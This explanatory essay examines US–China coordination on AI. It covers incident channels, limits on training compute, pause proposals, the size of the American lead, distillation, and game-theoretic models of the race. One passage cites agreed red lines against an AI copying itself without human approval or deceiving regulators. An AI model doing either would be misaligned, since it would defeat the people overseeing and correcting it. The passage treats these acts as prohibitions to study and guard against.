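# Can AI development be coordinated with China, and can people outside the United States affect it?

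## What would coordination on AI with China involve?

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI systems, and people who fear AI's dangers have proposed that the two countries restrain its development together. A common objection is that China will never agree, so American restraint would only give away the American lead. Supporters usually reply by asking how anyone knows that China would refuse.

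The argument intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who heads the US AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that within days President Trump had called the push a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media had called it an American containment strategy.

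Much of the debate about coordinating with China on AI is hard to settle because "coordination" can mean many different things. In the broad sense, it means that two or more parties act compatibly on AI, whether through a treaty, informal understandings or similar rules that each adopts separately. This includes both a telephone line between two governments and a shared ban on building more powerful AI.

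### Frontier models, compute and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, and governments have had to negotiate the definition. Before the first official AI talks of 2026, the industry analyst Paul Triolo expected the United States and China to begin with basic terms such as this one, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

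Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient for developing frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. US and allied export controls protect that lead by limiting which chips and chip-making machines companies may sell to China. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced AI chip China could buy under license was still the H200, from the second tier of the American chipmaker Nvidia's range (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

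Export controls are imposed by one side on the other, so they are not a form of coordination, but they affect how Beijing reads an American proposal for joint restraint. Amodei's essay asked for a slowdown and asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile response from China's commerce ministry.

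### Seven forms of coordination

The table runs roughly from the least demanding form to the most demanding.

| Form | What a party gives up | What it must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Similar domestic rules, adopted separately | Nothing to the other side; its own companies bear the cost | Nothing, as neither side's rules depend on the other's |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some secrecy about what it tests for | Whether the methods work, which it can find out by trying them |
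| Incident channel | The option of keeping a serious accident quiet | Whether a warning is true |
| Ban on a particular use | One military or commercial option | Whether the other side has kept AI out of that role |
| Limits on training | Any model that would exceed the limit | Where the other side's chips are and what they are running |
| Mutual halt | Further progress, and the leader's advantage | Chips, research, and the conduct of third countries |
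| Jointly run laboratory | The chance of dominating the other side | Whether the other side has a better laboratory in secret |

Governments can adopt compatible policies without talking to each other. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires security assessments from developers of large language models and keeps a register of AI services. Both governments therefore look at models before release, but for different reasons. As Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains, the American scheme is voluntary and focuses on a model's usefulness for cyberattacks, while the Chinese regulator mainly oversees online information and data.

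In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of overlap by coding 44 government and company documents line by line in the original languages. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since rescinded the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. Similar wording also shows only that officials worry about similar things, not that either government would accept a limit for the other's sake.

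The United States and China would have to meet to exchange testing methods. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected them to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that government specialists compare testing protocols and "red teaming", which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. MacCarthy and Schonander insist that this should not be a negotiation. They call for "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither side adopts a safeguard only because the other has promised to.

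Even an exchange this modest involves sensitive information. The US government classifies the benchmark it uses to decide which models need review, because publishing the threshold could reveal what the government knows about offensive hacking. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the model itself, and Asia Society warns that US officials can easily interpret this as a demand for American technology.

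The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious event involving AI, such as a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. The Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Researchers use superintelligence more narrowly, for AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. An incident channel can stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. If neither government reports an incident, there may have been none, or one of them may have chosen not to report it.

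The leaders have also endorsed limits on particular uses of AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. How much each side gave up is debatable. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in 2024 neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's; each already thought the policy wise, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. A wider ban would require larger concessions. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both sides could accept.

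None of these four forms restricts how powerful an AI system either country may build, so evidence for one form of coordination is not evidence for another. At his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On the same trip, according to Bessent, he accepted the limit on military use. His warning therefore did not rule out all coordination, but the military understanding is not a sign that either leader would accept a cap on training. The existence of small agreements also does not show whether they build the trust that larger ones need.

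### Restricting development itself

The most detailed proposal for limits on training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24 would be banned. That limit is low compared with what existing models have used. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

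To enforce such a ceiling, each side would have to know where the other's chips were. Under the proposal, no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many ordinary companies and university departments.

A limit can also apply to speed instead of size. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. The plan starts with evaluators inside each company, followed by common standards among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". China would be involved only in the third step, and Amodei acknowledges that some steps may be much harder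 than others.

A mutual halt goes further than a ceiling on training runs. A cap on compute alone would not stop progress, because better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence, while leaving people free to use the AI they already have. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful capabilities, that inspections might expose sensitive information, and that the United States would cede its technological lead. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, so other countries would have to join. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei would accept a pause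 if it were global, verifiable and included China.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) oppose a halt to advanced AI in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, a commentary that the Institute for Law & AI republished from Lawfare. They think a race is dangerous because the loser might face a rival with unassailable military power, so a country that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack before that happened. Yet they call AI disarmament a "nonstarter", because a state that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicine, science and wealth that the same models would have produced. Nuclear disarmament doesn't require a similar sacrifice, since a state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals.

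Their alternative relies on the fact that copying a model costs almost nothing. If the leading country shared its best model with the other, the two would be level at once and neither could dominate. A promise to share would not be credible, because either side could hand over an inferior model and hide a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to merge leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a single institution called OpenSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it, so that it had the best researchers and the most compute in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split inference compute, the processing power for running models rather than training them, roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies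 of it.

The plan still depends on trust between the two countries. OpenSeek reassures both sides only while it stays ahead of every other laboratory, and its staff would be well placed to take its discoveries home to a secret national project. An equal split of inference compute also conflicts with export controls, which are meant to keep China's share small. In 2026, after the commentary appeared, Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that had proved unusually good at finding software flaws. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo's judgment that such access is now "politically radioactive" in Washington, even though sharing one model for defensive purposes is a far smaller step than merging two laboratories. For anyone who shares the fears of Scher and colleagues, joint ownership also leaves the main problem unsolved, because nobody yet knows how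 to make a superintelligence safe.

### Who would have to act

On the American side, the decision would start in the White House. Bessent leads the talks because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already assigned to the Treasury, a department with little history in AI policy. The Commerce Department administers the chip controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government. CAISI cannot block a release, and it tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI only because those companies let it. Any agreement about how developers train or test AI would need their knowledge and either their consent or a law to compel them.

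Final authority in China lies with Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. Asia Society singles out two Standing Committee members: Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, whose responsibilities include the internet regulator, and Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology. He Lifeng, a vice premier, is Bessent's counterpart in trade talks with the United States. The Commerce Ministry has a stake because the first AI dialogue of 2026 was part of those talks, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Foreign Ministry represents China at international AI meetings, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans computing infrastructure. The companies that would have to comply include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

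Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model are mostly not the people with the power to make decisions. How much this matters depends on the form of coordination. Technical staff could run an exchange of testing methods with modest political backing. A ban on a military use would need the armed forces to take part, and in China they answer to the party through a separate chain of command. A limit on training would need economic planners and chip regulators, who may never join the diplomats' talks.

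In diplomacy, Track I means talks between governments, and Track II means unofficial talks among people such as scholars, think-tank staff and retired officers. The best-known Track II talks on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants named red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, has signed the series' statements on red lines. He cannot make commitments for any ministry, but he helped convene the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions, some of which test models. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with that community by mid-2026.

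## Why do many people think coordination with China is impossible?

People who think coordination with China is hopeless usually rely on some mixture of six claims:

- China does not want limits on AI.
- If China signed an agreement, it would cheat.
- Nobody could detect the cheating.
- An agreement would come too late to matter.
- Nobody outside China can change its mind.
- American restraint therefore only hands China the lead.

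### Who makes these claims

People who say that China does not want limits are often predicting what it would do if the United States slowed down alone. In Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, Robert Wright quotes a Microsoft executive who told a reporter in 2023 that Chinese institutions would not slow down "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". That may well be right, but China might still accept a limit that bound both countries. Wright replied that China was already regulating AI more strictly than the United States, and that if AI threw American society into chaos while China stayed stable, America would have lost anyway.

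*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, raises the worry about cheating. Its supporter of a mutual pause concedes that China might refuse an agreement, or might sign one and then secretly get around it. The supporter answers that each side would monitor the other's data centers, and that this would be less intrusive than past nuclear monitoring.

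Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that any agreement could cover enough people. He has written that AI chips "are everywhere" and that published algorithms keep improving, so five more developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. To enforce an agreement, Washington and Beijing would then have to catch violators in many other places too.

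Others think diplomacy is too slow. *America First*, an essay written after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, calls global coordination "famously hard and slow" and points to the dysfunction of the World Trade Organization. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that neither major US safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious incident.

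Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, spent months collecting the reasons people gave her for not trying to slow AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) took several from an earlier post by Alexander. One was that some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to". Another was that a slowdown would mostly affect the United States and its most careful companies, leaving the future to people elsewhere and to reckless developers. She had also heard that it is practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone as many people as coordination would require. If so, convincing foreign governments would seem impossible too.

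Some of the objections on her list have nothing to do with China. People told her that fast progress might be safer because it would be smoother, that regulators would not understand what they were regulating, and that campaigning for a slowdown would turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety. Anyone who holds these views could still oppose a slowdown even if China agreed to one.

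American officials mostly talk about keeping the US lead in AI. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and Bessent said it was important to stay ahead, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

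### Which premises the conclusion needs

The six claims can support two different conclusions: that no agreement is possible, and that the United States should not restrain itself.

An agreement would be impossible if China refused and nobody could change Beijing's mind. Cheating would rule out an agreement only if the United States could not detect it, because a government can make a deal with a rival it distrusts if it can catch violations in time to respond. People who think an agreement would come too late must think dangerous AI is close, and if it is, racing toward it is also more alarming.

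Whether the United States should restrain itself is a separate question. The case against restraint depends on two claims: that the United States would lose its lead by restraining itself, and that losing the lead would be worse than the danger restraint reduces. The United States could adopt a safety measure that only slightly reduces its lead even if China refused every agreement. If a measure would reduce the lead a lot, Chinese participation becomes more valuable, and it makes more sense to find out whether China would agree.

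In his dialogue, Alexander makes fun of people who confuse these two conclusions. The supporter keeps proposing an agreement that binds both countries, and the opponent keeps answering that America cannot pause alone. Alexander says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. He quotes the activist group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. He also quotes the researcher David Krueger, whose plan starts with a conditional pause among companies, followed by one between the United States and China.

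This defense works better for a full pause than for milder restraint. Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier, for example, would begin with American companies, and California and New York have pursued safety laws without waiting for China. For measures like these, the size of the American lead and the drawbacks of restraint matter a great deal.

### Where the race story came from

The idea that the United States is in an AI race with China is fairly recent. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,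 usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that Altman was using the story as a sales pitch.

Other companies also used competition with China as an argument. In 2018, while the Senate was questioning him about a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, used the Chinese threat to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Palantir later won defense contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won a deal worth $249 million.

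The story shaped policy under President Biden. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called in 2021 for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The government imposed broad export controls in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared the following month, some senior officials became convinced that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage.

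Opponents of regulation also used competition with China as an argument. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and cited it as a reason to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

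All this is a good reason to be suspicious when an executive invokes China, but a claim that benefits a company can still be true. China did publish a plan to lead the world in AI. American companies also disagree about how to win the race. Anthropic wants to restrict chip sales to China, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. This disagreement makes it harder to explain all the talk of a race as a single lobbying effort.

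Transformer accepts that some people who promote the story believe it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that China's leaders would come to see how important AGI was, and warned that the survival of free countries depended on the outcome. He then started a hedge fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Transformer presents this as an example of someone profiting from the story he told, though someone who believed Aschenbrenner's forecast would have made the same investments.

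Some people who worry about AI safety also sincerely argue for winning the race. Anyone who expects superintelligence to be enormously powerful has a strong reason to care who controls it. Alexander, who expects this, says people like him want to win because they are reluctant to let it "fall into the hands of dictators". He points out that effective altruists in Washington, who are closely associated with AI safety, worked on some of the strongest bills to preserve the American lead.

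Talk of a race can also make coordination harder. In the first line of its AI plan, the Trump administration says that the United States is in a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. By September 2026, Chinese experts were telling Qi that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who opposed a moratorium both aimed to contain China. If Chinese officials share this view, American talk of a race is part of why they distrust American proposals.

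### How large is the American lead?

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best American models available to the public, according to the most recent estimate. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a proprietary model had first matched the score of each leading open-weight model as of December 3, 2026. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

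The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 160. OpenAI had released a model scoring 157 in March and one scoring 162 in April, and the leading American models had since reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

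Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier during that time came from the United States.

Raschka's three-month figure may understate the American lead because, as he notes, American companies may have had models this good earlier without releasing them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data, but eight to ten months on tests with private data. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. But Chinese companies may also be holding back stronger models, which comparisons of open-weight models would miss.

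All these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have reached now, not how long Chinese developers would need to reach today's American level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* makes this distinction and points out that estimating the second requires a forecast of compute, talent and the help that AI itself gives to researchers.

If the United States halted AI development completely, and Chinese developers advanced as fast as American ones had, China would catch up in roughly three to seven months. It is therefore reasonable to fear that a long halt by the United States alone would lose the lead. Whether smaller measures would do so depends on how much they slow American developers.

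### What safety rules would cost

In 2025, Alexander tried to estimate that cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These would mainly require large AI companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

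Alexander estimated the cost of testing from the budgets of two nonprofits that already do similar work. He put METR's annual budget at $5 million and Apollo Research's at $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to replicate their tests. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of about 1 percent of training costs. Alexander added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside safety audits and technology that verifies where chips are.

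He then compared this with the American advantage in compute, which he put at ten to one. If training costs rise by 2 percent, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's biggest (10 divided by 1.02). Even if a single rule raised costs by 10 percent, ten times his estimate, the ratio would still be about nine to one. Ten such rules would double the cost of training and cut the ratio to five to one, and he agrees that costs adding up this way could matter in a close race.

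Newer data suggest a somewhat smaller US advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about 7.2 to 1. A 2 percent loss for the United States would still lower that ratio only slightly, to about 7.1.

Chip exports could change the balance much more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the US government allowed large sales of advanced chips. He finds it odd that some people who say safety rules would make the United States lose the race also support selling chips to China.

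He also thinks some safety rules could help the United States compete. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking where chips go would make smuggling them harder. A modest rule might also prevent an accident that would otherwise lead to much harsher regulation. He is more worried about laws like Colorado's, which burden the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. He expects China to compete mainly by adopting AI quickly.

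The estimate is convincing for the laws that Alexander examined, but it is weak evidence about the effects of deliberately slowing development. Measuring a law's effect in compute can also hide delays. Trump's executive order, for example, encourages 30 days of early government access. If companies delayed every release by that long, the delay would equal about a third of Raschka's three-month gap. Companies could keep developing new models during the review, though, so they would lose less ground in research than in products.

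### Would slowing American models slow Chinese ones?

Alexander thought a tenfold advantage in compute gave a lead of one to two years. The measured gap is shorter, so Chinese developers must be making up for some of their shortage of chips. One way is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

American officials and companies often say that Chinese developers keep up by copying American models. *America First* argues that if this is true, slowing the American frontier would slow both countries without a treaty. American companies might even keep their lead by continuing to improve models internally while releasing them more slowly. The essay describes this as speculation with little empirical grounding, and suggests measuring how much of each Chinese release depends on American models.

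Distillation is widespread. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that it had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

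A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the first supports American complaints of theft and the second credits Chinese engineers.

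Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the most careful attempt to measure the effect of distillation, examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. It estimates that distillation can make training several times more efficient, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. Some of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, whose R1 model scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a difficult mathematics test. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 72.6 percent, but a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent. Distilled models can also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. To learn to reason across many kinds of task, a model probably also needs large-scale training by trial and error, which requires more compute.

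Chinese developers could make progress even without distillation. DeepSeek has produced important algorithmic ideas, and *America First* acknowledges that American laboratories have adopted techniques from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Companies can also learn from a rival's success without using its models' outputs. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies produced reasoning models within months.

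Epoch AI doubts that talent and original research give Chinese companies an advantage over American ones. Running experiments takes a lot of compute, which favors richer companies, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But if American companies stopped, Chinese companies wouldn't need to be better at research to pass them.

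Chips are the main constraint on Chinese AI companies for now. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand, but it is much less sure about the longer term. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening. American companies can also use their best models to speed up their research, an advantage that would grow more slowly if they slowed down.

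If American companies advanced the frontier more slowly, Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat too, particularly if those companies also released less. But assuming it would slow by the same amount would be risky. A developer can get close to the frontier by copying, but passing it requires original research and enough compute. A brief American slowdown is therefore more likely to shrink the US lead than to put China ahead, while a long one would give Chinese chip production and research more time to catch up.

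### Diplomatic and technical ambition

Grace returned to the subject in April 2026 in *An easy coordination problem?*, asking what makes an agreement so hard. Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all say that AI could be extremely dangerous, and they are among the most powerful and capable people in the world. If the four agreed that they wanted a mutual pause, she thinks they could probably win over the others they needed and work out how to enforce it. They would also need China's leader, but she asks whether the problem is that he won't talk to them, that he can't be reasoned with, or that they have nothing he wants.

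In September, Altman and Musk joined Amodei in asking the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump rejected the idea and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Washington refused first, before anyone had found out what Beijing would accept. This was a setback for Grace's argument, since the executives could not quickly persuade their own president, though a public appeal is a small effort compared with the campaign she has in mind.

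Grace's broader complaint, from 2022, is that people in AI safety judge technical and diplomatic projects by different standards. Some of them spent years on the enormously ambitious project of designing a superintelligence that would be safe for everyone, and treated each obstacle as a reason to work harder. Yet many of the same people dismissed persuading the world not to build dangerous AI as unrealistic. Grace doesn't claim that a slowdown would be easy, and she is undecided about whether particular attempts are wise. She argues that it is far from obvious that coordination is harder than making superintelligence safe before anyone builds a dangerous version.

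One reply is that researchers can work on a technical problem without anyone's permission, and others can copy a solution once it exists, while an agreement needs governments to consent and to keep consenting for as long as it lasts. Yudkowsky adds that restraint by all the leading developers would only postpone the deadline, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until weaker developers could build the same thing. The world would have to stop progress in both hardware and software to remove the deadline.

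Grace thinks even a couple of years' delay could be very valuable, because researchers could use the time and politics and public opinion can change quickly. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason not to rely on a temporary agreement alone. But if safety research needs more time than the race allows, its success may depend on diplomacy.

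## Does either country gain by racing if the other holds back?

The claim that American restraint only hands China the lead depends on the assumption that a country gains by building advanced AI while its rival holds back. Ordinary arms races work this way. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when AI resembles an arms race.

Companies and governments are already racing to build AI, but racing may not be in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines rival cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each hoping to get its horse in before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy agents.

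### Grace's three games

In her 2022 essay, Grace described three games in which two players each choose whether to build or pass. A player who builds gives up one unit. In the first game, an arms race, a player who builds while the other passes takes everything the other has, worth ten units. If both build, neither gets ahead and each has wasted one unit. In the tables below, the players are the United States and China, and the American payoff is listed first.

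| Arms race | China builds | China passes |
|---|---|---|
| US builds | -1, -1 | 9, -10 |
| US passes | -10, 9 | 0, 0 |

If China passes, the United States gets 9 by building and 0 by passing. If China builds, the United States loses 1 by building and 10 by passing. The United States therefore does better by building whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both build and lose 1, although both would be better off if neither built, which makes this game a prisoner's dilemma.

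In the second game, the suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anyone builds.

| Suicide race | China builds | China passes |
|---|---|---|
| US builds | -11, -11 | -11, -10 |
| US passes | -10, -11 | 0, 0 |

Passing is now the best choice for the United States whether China passes or builds. If China passes, the United States gets 0 by passing and -11 by building. If China builds, the United States loses everything either way, and building too would only add the expense. Neither country needs a treaty to stop it from building, and Grace compares this to the whole world not eating sand.

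Few people are that pessimistic about AI. In the third game, there is a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything. If it doesn't, the rules of the arms race apply. Each payoff is therefore halfway between those in the first two games.

| 50 percent chance of catastrophe | China builds | China passes |
|---|---|---|
| US builds | -6, -6 | -1, -10 |
| US passes | -10, -1 | 0, 0 |

If China passes, the United States does better by passing too (0) than by building (-1). If China builds, the United States does better by building (-6) than by passing (-10). China faces the same choice, so this is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and otherwise prefers to race. The outcome is stable if both countries pass or if both build, but each would rather both pass.

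Other writers call this a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people want to race because they believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. They argue that these same beliefs imply that the race is a trust dilemma and that cooperation is the better strategy.

### How dangerous does AI have to be?

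Grace says she made up the numbers in these games, and points out that human extinction is not just ten times as bad as the research costs of powerful AI. The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let p be the probability that building causes a catastrophe, V the prize that a lone builder takes from the other side, L each side's loss in a catastrophe, and c the cost of building.

A country that builds alone can expect (1 - p)V - pL - c. Passing would give it 0, so building alone pays only if

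p < (V - c)/(V + L).

With Grace's numbers, this is 9/20, or 45 percent.

Against a rival that builds, a country can expect -pL - c if it builds too, and -(1 - p)V - pL if it passes. The expected loss from catastrophe, pL, is the same either way. Building therefore pays if (1 - p)V is greater than c, which means

p < 1 - c/V.

With Grace's numbers, this is 90 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Best reply if the rival passes | Best reply if the rival builds | Type of game |
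|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 45% to 90% | Pass | Build | Assurance game |
| Above 90% | Pass | Pass | Suicide race |

With these numbers, defeat is as bad for a country as extinction. If extinction is instead ten times worse than defeat, L is 100 and the lower threshold falls to 9/110, about 8 percent. The upper threshold stays at 90 percent.

At the levels of risk that AI executives talk about, the size of L can decide which game the countries are in. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10 percent, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong. At 10 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if L is 10 and an assurance game if L is 100. The post ignores the cost of building and finds a similar pattern. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the lower threshold is 10 percent, and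 if it is 99 times as bad, the lower threshold is 1 percent. One commenter objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, because the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe to pursue its own values. The lower threshold would then be 50 percent.

Whether a country gains by racing against a restrained rival depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how bad it considers defeat compared with extinction. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about whether a country gains by racing.

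### How much trust does restraint need?

In an assurance game, each country has to guess what the other will do. In Grace's third game, suppose the United States is 80 percent sure that China will pass. Passing then has an expected payoff of -2, because there is a 20 percent chance of losing ten. Building also has an expected payoff of -2. The United States should therefore pass only if it is more than 80 percent sure of China. In general, the confidence it needs is

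((1 - p)V - c)/(pL).

If L is 100, the United States needs only 8 percent confidence at the same level of risk. At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, it would need 80 percent confidence.

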